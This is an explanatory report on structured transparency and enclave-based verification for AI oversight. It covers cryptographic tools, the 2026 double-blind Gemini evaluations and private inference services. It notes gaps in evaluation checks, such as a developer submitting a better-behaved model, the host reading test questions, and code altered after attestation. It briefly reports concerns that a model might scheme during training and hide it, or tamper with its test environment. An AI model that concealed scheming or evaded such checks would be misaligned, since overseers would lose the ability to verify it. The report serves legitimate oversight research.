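# Structured Transparency and Privacy-Preserving Verification for AI Oversight

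## What structured transparency is and the tools it relies on

Structured transparency means designing information flows to control who learns what, when they learn it and how they may use it, while revealing nothing else. The idea grew out of privacy research and cryptography. Its proponents have since applied it to medical records, official statistics, policing, arms control and the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI).

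Structured transparency addresses the problem that checking one fact often means seeing many others. A tax inspector reads a company's books to check whether it paid what it owed. A regulator may ask for an AI developer's model to check whether the developer tested it properly. The overseer, meaning whoever has the right to check a claim, then holds material that it could leak, sell or use for another purpose. This gives it power over the prover, the party whose claim is being checked.

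In a 2018 talk on surveillance, Ben Garfinkel, who later helped write the framework, used the example of a bag that might hold a bomb. A police officer with no tools can either open the bag and see everything else the traveller packed, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With an accurate sniffer dog, the officer learns only whether there is a bomb, and the traveller can see that a dog did the search and hear whether it barked. Real dogs make mistakes, and each false bark leads the officer to open an innocent traveller's bag, so the gain in privacy depends on the dog's accuracy. Still, the example shows that how much privacy people lose for the sake of security depends partly on the tools available. Garfinkel worried about too much surveillance, as governments gather ever more data on their citizens, and about too little, if some future weapon were so cheap to build that only close monitoring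 would catch the people building it.

He also mentioned that staff at the US National Security Agency once used the slang word LoveInt for looking up partners and former partners in intelligence data. The damage may extend beyond the people whose data is collected. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that a state which expands its view of society without limit eventually erodes the consent and cooperation its own capacity depends on.

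### Privacy as appropriate flow

The framework takes its idea of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she sought to explain what is wrong with watching people in public, which older theories of privacy handled badly. She argued that each social setting, such as a clinic or a school, has norms about who shares what information with whom, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms.

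*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a full norm five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information flows. Consent is one transmission principle, and a warrant, which a judge grants once the police have shown probable cause, is another. Changing a single parameter produces a different flow. For example, someone walking down a street can see the people who see her, but a video camera removes that reciprocity even though she is just as much "in public" as before. Nissenbaum does not equate privacy with secrecy. Clients expect to see a lawyer's credentials and tax offices expect to see earnings, and on her account neither disclosure gives up any privacy.

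Eric Drexler, an engineer and writer on emerging technologies, proposed the name "structured transparency". Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Garfinkel and others set out the framework in 2020 and revised it in 2024. They were associated with the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and with OpenMined, which builds open-source privacy software. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) applied the framework to AI in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. They start from a desired information flow: who should know what, when, and what they may do with it.

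That last element goes slightly beyond Nissenbaum's five parameters, which don't include how data is used. Her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a parameter. In the 2019 article she says she is increasingly inclined to agree, because a company can avoid every condition on a data transfer by buying the firm that holds the data.

### Why information is hard to control

Bluemke and colleagues describe four obstacles to a precise flow. One is the copy problem, which is that a sender loses control of information as soon as someone else has a copy. OpenMined's *Limitations of Information Flows* uses the example of a song, which the first buyer can pass on to every other possible buyer. Law may forbid this, but computers work by making copies, and software that really prevents copying needs deep access to the user's machine. In AI, the critical file contains the model weights,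 the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A developer who publishes them has no technical means of preventing a dangerous use afterwards and may never hear of it.

The bundling problem arises when a fact is believable only if other facts are revealed with it. A bartender needs to know whether a customer is old enough to drink, but the driving licence that proves it also shows her height and eye colour. The bartender would have no reason to believe a card that read only "over 18". Surveillance has a similar problem. In OpenMined's illustration, the owner of a doorbell camera cares about perhaps 0.01 percent of the footage but has to record the other 99.99 percent to get it. Some bundles are artificial, as when a website demands an email address it has no technical need for before showing an article. Cryptography is little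 help where a powerful party prefers to keep two things together.

The edit problem is that whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. For example, an auditor might approve a model in March, and a customer might unknowingly receive a modified version in May. The 2020 version of the framework did not list this problem, but the 2023 paper and the 2024 revision did. The omission is especially serious for AI because developers keep adjusting models after an audit.

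A trusted third party could deal with all of these difficulties, but it would then know more than anyone else, and somebody would have to watch it. This is the recursive oversight problem, which OpenMined illustrates with a university. A student who studies medical records might misuse them, so the supervisor keeps the records on her own machine and observes what the student does there. Now the supervisor can misuse them. The university can watch the supervisor, but then someone has to watch the university. Political systems handle this regress by dividing power among bodies that check one another. A file is harder to divide because it is normally stored whole on one machine.

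### The five components

To deal with these problems, the framework separates an information flow into five requirements, though few flows need all five. Bluemke and colleagues illustrate them with a letter, which is easiest to follow alongside the case that matters more here, an outside evaluator testing a developer's AI model.

Input privacy means that whoever carries or processes the information cannot read it. The envelope lets the post office deliver a letter without learning its contents. Similarly, input privacy lets the evaluator run agreed tests on the AI model without obtaining its weights.

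Output privacy concerns what a recipient can infer from the information she legitimately receives. The letter's author leaves out the sensitive parts, and OpenMined's *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity* adds that the reader should be unable to deduce them from the rest. Output privacy usually fails because the reader can deduce them. Nissenbaum recalls the database matching of the 1980s, in which officials could compare a list of welfare recipients with a list of federal employees and find fraud that neither list revealed on its own. An evaluator who collects enough answers from a model may likewise learn details of its workings that the developer meant to keep private.

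Input verification lets the recipient check where the information came from. For example, the letter carries a signature, and the evaluator gets proof of which version of the model she is testing.

Output verification lets the recipient of a result check that it was calculated correctly and that nobody tampered with it, much as an accountant checks that a tax return follows from the company's books. In AI oversight, the evaluator wants evidence that the developer ran her test code exactly as she wrote it and reported the true result.

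Flow governance determines who can authorise or change the arrangement. Bluemke and colleagues illustrate it with a safe whose combination lock only the intended recipient can open, and with a deposit box that needs several keys. The deposit box seems the better example, because flow governance is meant to stop any single party from changing the terms. A sensitive test of an AI model, for instance, might need the agreement of the developer, a funder and a public body.

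In principle, privacy and verification conflict, because hiding information also makes it harder to check whether it is genuine. Cryptography reduces this conflict. Bluemke and colleagues argue that an auditor could confirm that a test ran correctly while learning nothing beyond its result. They regard this as a way out of recursive oversight, since the auditor never acquires the material that would make it dangerous. This is right about the auditor, but the people who write the test and build the equipment must still be trusted, and they may need oversight too.

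Structured transparency addresses how to enforce a chosen information flow, but not which flow is right, as its originators acknowledge. A company could train an algorithm on its users' browsing with every record encrypted, publish nothing that exposes any individual, and then use the algorithm to manipulate them. It would still have met all the framework's privacy requirements. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), which offers a different method of mapping who in an organisation can answer which questions, includes the same caveat about the demands for information it starts from. Nissenbaum's theory does contain a test of legitimacy. She would judge a norm by the interests of the people it affects, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality, for example, is justified partly because frightened patients lie to their doctors. She presumes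 that established norms are legitimate unless shown otherwise, and concedes that critics may call this naive because powerful people have often set those norms. Structured transparency uses her account of flows but not her test, so whoever designs the system has to decide which flows are legitimate.

### The tools

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the simplest working pattern, which uses OpenMined's software library PySyft. A researcher sends a question to a model's owner, the owner approves it, and the researcher receives the answer without learning anything else about the owner's systems. Requiring the owner's approval suits cooperative research but weakens compulsory oversight, because an owner with something to hide can refuse the question. The tools below can place tighter controls on this exchange, and each requires trust in something different.

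A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a file or value now without revealing it. The prover feeds the file *m* and a random number *r* into a hash function *H*, a public formula that turns an input of any length into a short string, and hands over c = H(r, m). The widely used function SHA-256 produces a string usually written as 64 characters. Later the prover can disclose *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute c to check that it matches. This works because nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint, or to recover the file from the fingerprint. The random number protects short values. Without it, an outsider could discover a committed number of computer chips by hashing every plausible number until one matched. Commitments serve input verification and are the standard answer to the edit problem. The overseer has to trust the hash function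 and keep c where the prover cannot replace it. A commitment also does not show that the file's contents are true, since a prover can commit to a falsified training log.

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it from the machine's owner. In a process called attestation, the processor hashes the software in the enclave and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A remote party then compares the hash with that of the program it expected. Enclaves therefore provide input privacy, and attestation supports output verification. Enclaves also run ordinary programs at close to normal speed, which makes them attractive for large AI models. However, the parties must trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the machine, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets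 from enclaves by exploiting hardware flaws. Someone must also read the program, because attestation identifies the software but does not show whether it is harmless. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports a small pilot with staff of the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, in which an open-source model stood in for Anthropic's own. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary Gemini model.

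A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a woman can convince a man who cannot tell red from green that two otherwise identical balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. He shows her the balls, hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she saw no difference, she would have about a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, he is confident that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red. Practical versions use equations about a computation instead of balls. Garfinkel cites 2016 work by Joshua Kroll that uses such proofs to show that an agency is still applying an approved procedure, without publishing the procedure's details. These proofs support input and output verification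 while preserving input privacy. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, but does have to trust the mathematics, the software that checks the proof and, in some schemes, the people who generated the starting parameters. Producing a proof takes much more computing than the original calculation. The proof also covers only numbers, so other evidence is needed to link those numbers to events in the world.

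Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Garfinkel gives the example of a man who robs three banks. The police could collect tens of thousands of people's records from the phone masts near the banks and look for a number that appears at all three. A protocol published in 2014 produces only the names common to all the lists, perhaps one or two, and discloses none of the other records. MPC provides input privacy and can also provide flow governance, because the calculation cannot proceed unless enough of the parties take part. Each party must trust that the others supplied honest inputs and will not collude in greater numbers than the protocol tolerates. The result can still reveal an input. If two people use MPC to compute the sum of their salaries, each can subtract their own to learn the other's. Bluemke and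 colleagues note that MPC requires heavy traffic between the parties, while homomorphic encryption, a related technique for calculating directly on encrypted data, needs less communication but far more computation.

Differential privacy deals with leaks of that sort by adding calibrated noise to published results. Take two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and a randomised procedure M that answers questions about them. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible answers,

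Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy, one person's presence in the data can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.72 when ε is 1. For a simple count at ε = 0.1, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 10, which barely affects a count of 4,000 but obscures a count of 3. Privacy losses also accumulate. Ten such answers have a combined guarantee of ε = 1, so the holder of the data has to limit the number of questions. Differential privacy provides the output privacy component of structured transparency. In the standard arrangement, everyone must trust the organisation that holds the raw records, adds the noise and chooses ε. The method suits statistics about populations but is a poor fit for an overseer's question about one particular company, because the noise would hide that company's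 influence on the answer.

An anonymous credential is a signed token that proves an attribute without identifying its holder. An issuer, such as a licensing office, checks a person's documents once and signs a set of attributes. The holder can later prove to a bartender, typically with a zero-knowledge proof, that she has a valid signature on a birth date more than 18 years ago. The bartender learns neither the date nor her name, and in well-designed schemes cannot link one visit to the next even with the issuer's help. The credential therefore provides input verification without bundling in other information about her. Bluemke and colleagues suggest a similar approach for reports of AI accidents, so that an employee could prove where she works without saying who she is. They had in mind the faked screenshots of Microsoft's Bing Chat that circulated among real ones on Twitter. The verifier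 must trust the issuer, who may check carelessly or sign false attributes, and also needs some assurance that the holder has not lent her credential to someone else.

### Oversight and surveillance

All these tools work as well for an agency that spies on a population as for a regulator that inspects a company. Whether a system counts as oversight or surveillance depends on its terms of use, and most real systems fall between the two.

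Oversight differs from surveillance partly in the scope of its questions. In oversight, both sides can state the question in advance, such as whether a model is the version that passed the audit, whereas surveillance involves collecting data before deciding what to ask. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, a law review article, makes a similar distinction in American policing. It argues that searching a large private database differs in kind from ordinary mass surveillance if the search starts from a crime and looks for the person, rather than starting from a person and looking for a crime, discloses details only above a high threshold of confidence, and withholds whatever is unlikely to bear on the case. Drexler's essay *Security without Dystopia* proposes adding a "query budget", a cap on the number of questions, to prevent an overseer who may ask about any person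 from asking about everyone.

Oversight and surveillance also differ in whom they observe. Oversight typically applies to those who hold some power or have accepted some duty, such as a bank, an AI developer or a state that has signed an arms treaty. Surveillance covers people at large who have done nothing to invite it. The filtered dragnet is hard to classify because it gives narrow answers but scans everyone's records. People who object to the scanning itself will not be much reassured by how little it reveals. Nissenbaum argued in 2004 that an information flow can breach the norms of its setting even when the information was never secret, which gives their objection some support.

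The information an overseer keeps after a check affects what it can do later. A sniffer dog leaves no record of the bags it checked, but a doorbell camera stores footage by default, and police in the United States have asked for such footage to monitor protesters. An overseer can often keep only the answer and a cryptographic commitment to the underlying file, which lets it reopen a dispute without storing the file. Drexler proposes time windows that allow access to recent data for an active threat and seal the historical record. Time windows can also delay access to sensitive operations until a later review.

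Control over the rules is probably the hardest of the terms to secure. A programmer can widen a search filter by editing a line, whereas nobody can retrain an explosives dog overnight to detect banned books. If the operator can make that edit alone, only policy keeps the search narrow and prevents the system from being used for surveillance. Drexler proposes requiring several keyholders for sensitive permissions and making those permissions revocable. His sketch of a domestic security system also allows access to broader data when there is strong evidence of a serious threat, much as a subpoena would. Somebody has to judge that evidence, and requiring several keyholders offers little protection if they all answer to the same minister.

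## The 2026 double-blind evaluations of a Gemini model

In the summer of 2026, two outside organisations tested Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave on Google's cloud. The partners call the tests double-blind because the evaluators should not see the model's weights and Google should not see the evaluators' questions. Google DeepMind announced the tests on 27 August. The tests appear to be the first to use an enclave to protect real secrets on both sides of an AI evaluation.

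### Why each side holds something back

An evaluator usually tests a proprietary model through the developer's API, the interface that paying customers use. This puts the evaluator's questions on the developer's servers in readable form. If the questions later slip into training data, the next model may score well because it was trained on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the joint technical report on the Gemini evaluations, cites a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues as strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of the 31 models that paper covered. Developers promise by contract not to keep an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator cannot check whether they do, and an engineer can break the promise by accident.

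The developer could instead send her the weights, but it could never be sure that she had deleted them. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark. Some evaluators get direct access to weights for other kinds of tests, but they tend to work for the developer or have close ties to it.

The developer also loses from this stand-off, because a sceptic can always attribute a good score to leaked questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the model to a student whose perfect mark means little because they glimpsed the exam paper beforehand.

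One of the evaluators was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. AVERI took its questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined's PySyft software coordinated both evaluations.

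The partners describe the model as "frontier-class", which seems generous. Google had released the stable version in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But the weights were a trade secret, and that matters more than the model's abilities for testing the method.

### The protocol

An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the company that owns the machine. In a double-blind evaluation, two customers who do not trust each other share the machine, so the enclave must also protect each from the other.

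The textbook version of this problem has two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that takes two numbers, names the owner of the larger and deletes everything. Each of them confirms that the enclave is running exactly that program, and only then sends in a balance. In the evaluation, weights and test questions take the place of the balances. The full procedure runs as follows:

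1. One party launches the enclave with an operating system that has no keyboard, screen or remote login. This party pays for the machine and can switch it off, but has no other privilege.
2. As the software loads, each layer hashes the next one before handing over control. The layers run from the firmware through the core of the operating system to PySyft itself. Engineers call each hash a measurement.
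3. The processor signs the measurements with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The signed report also contains a public key that the enclave has just generated, so that only this enclave, running this software, can decrypt what the parties send.
4. Each party checks the report for itself. It verifies the signature, looks for a random number that it has just supplied (which rules out an old report), and compares every measurement with the value it expects. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
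5. The parties upload their material through an encrypted channel. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends the questions and any code for grading the answers.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it. PySyft runs nothing until both have done so.
7. The enclave runs the model on the questions.
8. The results go to one party or to both, as the two sides agreed when they submitted their code.
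9. The host shuts the enclave down, which destroys the keys that protected its memory.

Before the upload, either side can give the other a fake model or set of questions in the right format. The recipient can then write code that works with the real version without seeing it.

In AVERI's evaluation, only AVERI could decrypt the questions and answers, and its staff graded the answers themselves. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method had worked from end to end but not how Gemini behaved.

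### Approving software that one side cannot read

In step 4, each party needs to know which measurements to expect. A hash alone shows only that the enclave is running some fixed program, not which one. Reproducible builds link the hash to the source code, because anyone who repeats the process that turns the code into a working program gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. An evaluator can rebuild the system from its public source code or ask an auditor to do so. One honest person who publishes a different hash is enough to expose a swapped program, but someone has to do the rebuild.

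The lowest layers are an exception because processor makers keep their microcode and security firmware closed. Trask and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because both parties already rely on the same manufacturer to sign the report. They add that every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator cannot target one customer with a special version.

Reproducible builds don't help with step 6, where the problem is that the code itself may be secret. The way a developer runs its model is valuable, and the way an evaluator grades the answers may be too. Both want to keep their code private, but neither should approve a program that might copy its data out of the enclave.

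Trask and colleagues get around this by using the fact that secret code is made of small public operations. A language model's proprietary design is largely an arrangement of public functions, from libraries such as PyTorch, that add and multiply arrays of numbers. The developer can black out the arrangement, and a tool called syft-restrict then checks that the blacked-out part calls only functions on an agreed allow-list, none of which can reach the network. The evaluator can't read the code she approves, but she knows it can't send her questions anywhere. She can hide her grading code in the same way, although the developer must also make sure that the allowed functions can't leak the model through the results.

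The allow-list restricts where data can go, but it does not show that the hidden code runs the model as customers receive it. No step in the protocol ties the weights in the enclave to the weights used to serve the public, so a developer could cheat without misusing the questions, by submitting a better-behaved model.

### When the party under test owns the machine

The tests ran on one NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory, attached to a host protected by Intel's enclave technology, TDX. Trask and colleagues report where this set-up fell short of their design.

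Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so some proprietary ones remained. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code or restrict it to the allow-list, a limitation it knew about and accepted.

The enclave ran Google's Confidential Space operating system. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. However, each build takes private signing keys as an input, so outsiders cannot reproduce an individual build and compare the hashes.

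Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, although the design calls for each party to do its own checking without a central service.

These shortcomings would matter less if the cloud belonged to a company other than Google. The usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to cheat the customer, and that they have little reason to. Here the cloud provider was also the company under test, the one party with a motive to read the questions. AVERI relied on Google's uninspected code, Google's build of the operating system and Google's confirmation of what was running. Google took much less risk, since its weights stayed on its own cloud throughout.

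Even so, the set-up protects reasonably well against accidental contamination, which is probably more common than deliberate cheating. The questions were never stored in an ordinary log that a later training run might include, so someone at Google would have had to tamper with the system on purpose to read them. None of the partners reports any sign of that, and Google would have gained little from it. But Isaac and colleagues overstate the protection when they write that Google "cannot see" the test prompts, because the set-up cannot guarantee this against a developer determined to cheat. A regulator that expected resistance would want to use another company's cloud, or at least verify the attestation itself.

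Nearly everything known about the tests comes from people who took part. Half of the technical report's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation. One of them, Trask, also lists OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names Google as an early funder. MINT Research reports that Brundage has said AVERI took no compensation for the work. AVERI's policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies, but it accepts free API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

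### Two predecessors

The 2024 pilot that OpenMined ran with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic had no real secrets to protect. The stand-in model was GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of the public biology dataset CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's questions. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture. The trust arrangements were better than in 2026 in one respect, because the enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation, and neither company was under test.

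The 2024 pilot took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to get from a proposed computation to a result, even though everyone was on a single call and nothing confidential was at stake. Moving the files, running the model and returning the output took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. In 2026, Trask and colleagues similarly named legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, well ahead of computing.

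*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to verify that the public model is the one that was tested, which the Gemini protocol does not do. The auditor and a regulator first agree on a test. The developer loads its encrypted weights into an enclave, the auditor loads the encrypted test, and the enclave publishes a signed record of the result in a public log, with hashes of the model and the test. The developer later serves customers from another enclave, which stops if the hash of its weights differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the audited model and the audit score. If an answer is dangerous, the user can take that statement to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

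The University of Cambridge team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which did not support GPUs. They compressed Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to four bits per parameter to make it fit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with ordinary machines. Speeds and prices are based on tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model |
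|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference. Their prices imply that this figure is for a CPU without an enclave, and that the enclave version costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, since the enclave only roughly doubles the price. They expect a production version on suitable GPUs to cost as little as five times the baseline.

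The enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, they gave toxic replies at similar rates, but the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU, partly because of its lower precision. A regulator who audited only the compressed model could not be sure how the large one behaves.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to fake, but an attacker needs to break only one of the enclaves to steal the secrets.

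### Models that need many chips

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of their method at under 5 percent, a figure they took from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post about the H100 and did not measure themselves. Their model fitted on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need thirteen H100s just to store its parameters, and the largest models are growing past that size. Chips that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results, and all of that traffic has to be encrypted as well.

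More recent measurements suggest that confidential computing can run within a single server with little loss of speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads with the protection on and off, on a machine with eight B200 chips, the generation after the H100. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5 percent of its speed on four chips and about 3 percent on eight. Badly configured software lost far more. One standard package lost 34 to 39 percent on a single chip because the protection forced the chip to wait after each token, but a software patch removed nearly all of the loss.

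The loss also depended on answer length. On eight chips it fell from about 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens to about 1 percent for answers of 2,048, so a safety test with short answers would have a loss near the top of that range. The loss was larger for training than for answering questions, typically 10 to 13 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a firm that presumably benefits from low figures. They assumed the hardware was secure and did not time attestation or start-up.

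These percentages hardly matter to a regulator, because a benchmark of a few thousand questions takes little compute even at a 40 percent loss. A server with eight B200s has almost 1,500 gigabytes of usable memory, so it could in principle hold a model of about a trillion parameters at one byte each.

Protecting a model that needs several servers is harder. With the protection on, NVIDIA's direct route between the network card and the GPU's memory does not work, so data has to go through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead this adds. OpenMined warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster might reveal details of the model. Trask and colleagues list encrypted clusters as their next milestone, so the method is still only planned for the largest models.

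### What a regulator could test this way

This kind of venue is most useful when the questions are dangerous or lose their value once the developer has seen them. A government's test of hacking ability, for example, may reveal which software weaknesses the government knows about. With an enclave, an agency could keep its questions secret and reuse them on several companies' models and on each new version. Isaac and colleagues single out cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) records that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in March to do joint research with OpenMined on evaluations in which models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential, for reasons that include national security.

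The law is starting to create demand for outside evaluations. MINT Research reports that an Illinois act signed in July 2026, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028 and to publish summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to giving qualified outside evaluators adequate access. An enclave could supply part of that access, regardless of what passing a test proves about safety. However, a compulsory scheme would have to remove the developer's veto in step 6 and, if the developer hosts the machine, its power to switch the machine off.

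The Gemini tests only asked the model questions and collected its answers, but many important tests need more access. Some evaluators want to read or alter a model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it works. Others want to fine-tune the model, or train it further, for instance to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. These tests put the developer's secrets at greater risk, because activations reveal something of the model's design and a fine-tuned copy is nearly as valuable as the original. Trask and colleagues plan to add tools that let an evaluator specify operations on a model's internals without seeing its architecture.

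The hardware can probably handle fine-tuning. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a prototype on the same combination of Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. It produces signed evidence of fine-tuning, compression, evaluation and chat sessions, with an overhead below 11 percent for common operations. Training data is often too large for the enclave's memory, and the software reads it from outside in random order, so the prototype identifies the dataset with a type of hash that doesn't depend on the order. But the developer does the work and proves afterwards what it did, so the system doesn't have to limit what a distrustful evaluator with her own secret code may learn about the model's internals. The threat model also excludes physical attacks and side channels, such as leaks through timing.

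The enclave is also poorly suited to testing AI agents, which often need tools and a network, while the enclave depends on blocking outbound connections. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves might make tests of hacking ability safer, since if a model tampered with its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. This looks optimistic, because their protocol measures the software as it loads, and they warn that an administrator with remote access could change code after the report had gone out. A model that altered a running program might go undetected in the same way.

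Access to training was also missing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in July 2026 that a model may begin to scheme partway through training and then hide it, or lose the visible signs, before release. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, as MINT Research describes. A checkpoint is another set of weights, so the existing protocol could handle one with little change. Apollo also wants to see the training data and the record of how the developer responded to warning signs, but an enclave that only answers queries can supply neither.

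## Private AI services that run in secure enclaves

Private inference means running an AI model on a user's prompts without letting the company that operates the model read them. The company keeps the model in a secure enclave and offers attestation as evidence of which software handles the prompts. In the Gemini evaluations, partners who had agreed on the code used enclaves and attestation for a few tests. Private inference services have to work continuously, for strangers, on software that engineers keep changing, so they are the largest live trial of enclaves for AI. Apple, Google and Meta all have versions in production, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the LessWrong forum.

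Providers without enclaves can only promise to keep prompts private. Under a common contract term, "zero data retention", the provider agrees to discard prompts and answers after processing them. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security firm Dragos put fake passwords and unique web links into nearly two million prompts to see whether anyone would use them, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Each fake secret appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have seen that prompt. Thieves took a couple of hundred of the planted cloud-computing keys and used some of them for tens of thousands of requests. Dragos had sent some of the leaked prompts with zero data retention switched on, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

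### From the encrypted prompt to the public log

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design. When a user asks a question, the phone receives a short list of servers that are likely to be free. Each server's hardware has signed measurements of the software it is running, and the phone compares these with a public list of releases. The phone then encrypts the prompt so that only matching servers can decrypt it, and the equipment that relays the request never holds the key.

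The server decrypts the prompt, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data. It picks new random storage keys at every restart, so anything it wrote to disk by mistake becomes unreadable. Apple left out the tools that administrators normally use to repair a server, including remote login and general-purpose logs. Only performance and error measurements that Apple specified in advance can leave the machine.

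The public list of releases is an append-only log, so Apple can add an entry but cannot remove one without detection. Since phones send data only to servers whose software is in the log, Apple could not run a version that spied on users without leaving a permanent record of it. Apple also promised to publish the software itself, give researchers a simulated server to test it on, and pay for the faults they find. These measures discourage cheating but do not prevent it. Apple allows itself up to 90 days between logging a release and publishing it, so a bad version could handle prompts for weeks before anyone outside could examine it. Apple also publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts and releases the rest as compiled programs, which are much harder to read.

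Apple assumes that an attacker may still break into a few servers, so it also hides who sent each request. A relay run by another company conceals the phone's network address, and a single-use anonymous credential shows that the request is legitimate. An attacker who controls one server can therefore read a small share of the prompts but cannot direct a chosen person's prompts to that server.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an assessment by a security firm, calls Apple's design exceptional but notes that Apple still has to process readable text because homomorphic encryption does not yet scale to large language models.

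Apple had the advantage of making the chip, the operating system and the phone that checks them, while most AI developers rent other companies' machines. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes how to build a private service on rented machines when the model owner, the user and the cloud provider do not trust one another. It covers keeping both the model's weights and the user's prompts secret, so developers have their own reason to want enclaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the user's ability to verify the software as optional, writing that without it the prompts could still stay confidential, but the user would have to trust the model owner explicitly. For users who do not want to rely on the model owner's word, being able to verify the software is the main reason to choose private inference.

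OpenAI began a closed test of a service called Private Inference in late November 2026. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* that OpenAI had not disclosed how the service works, who was testing it or when it would launch.

### The incidents of November 2026

Several smaller companies already offered private inference as their main selling point. Serious faults in three of them, Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, were exposed in November. Miller (2026) compares the three cases in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*.

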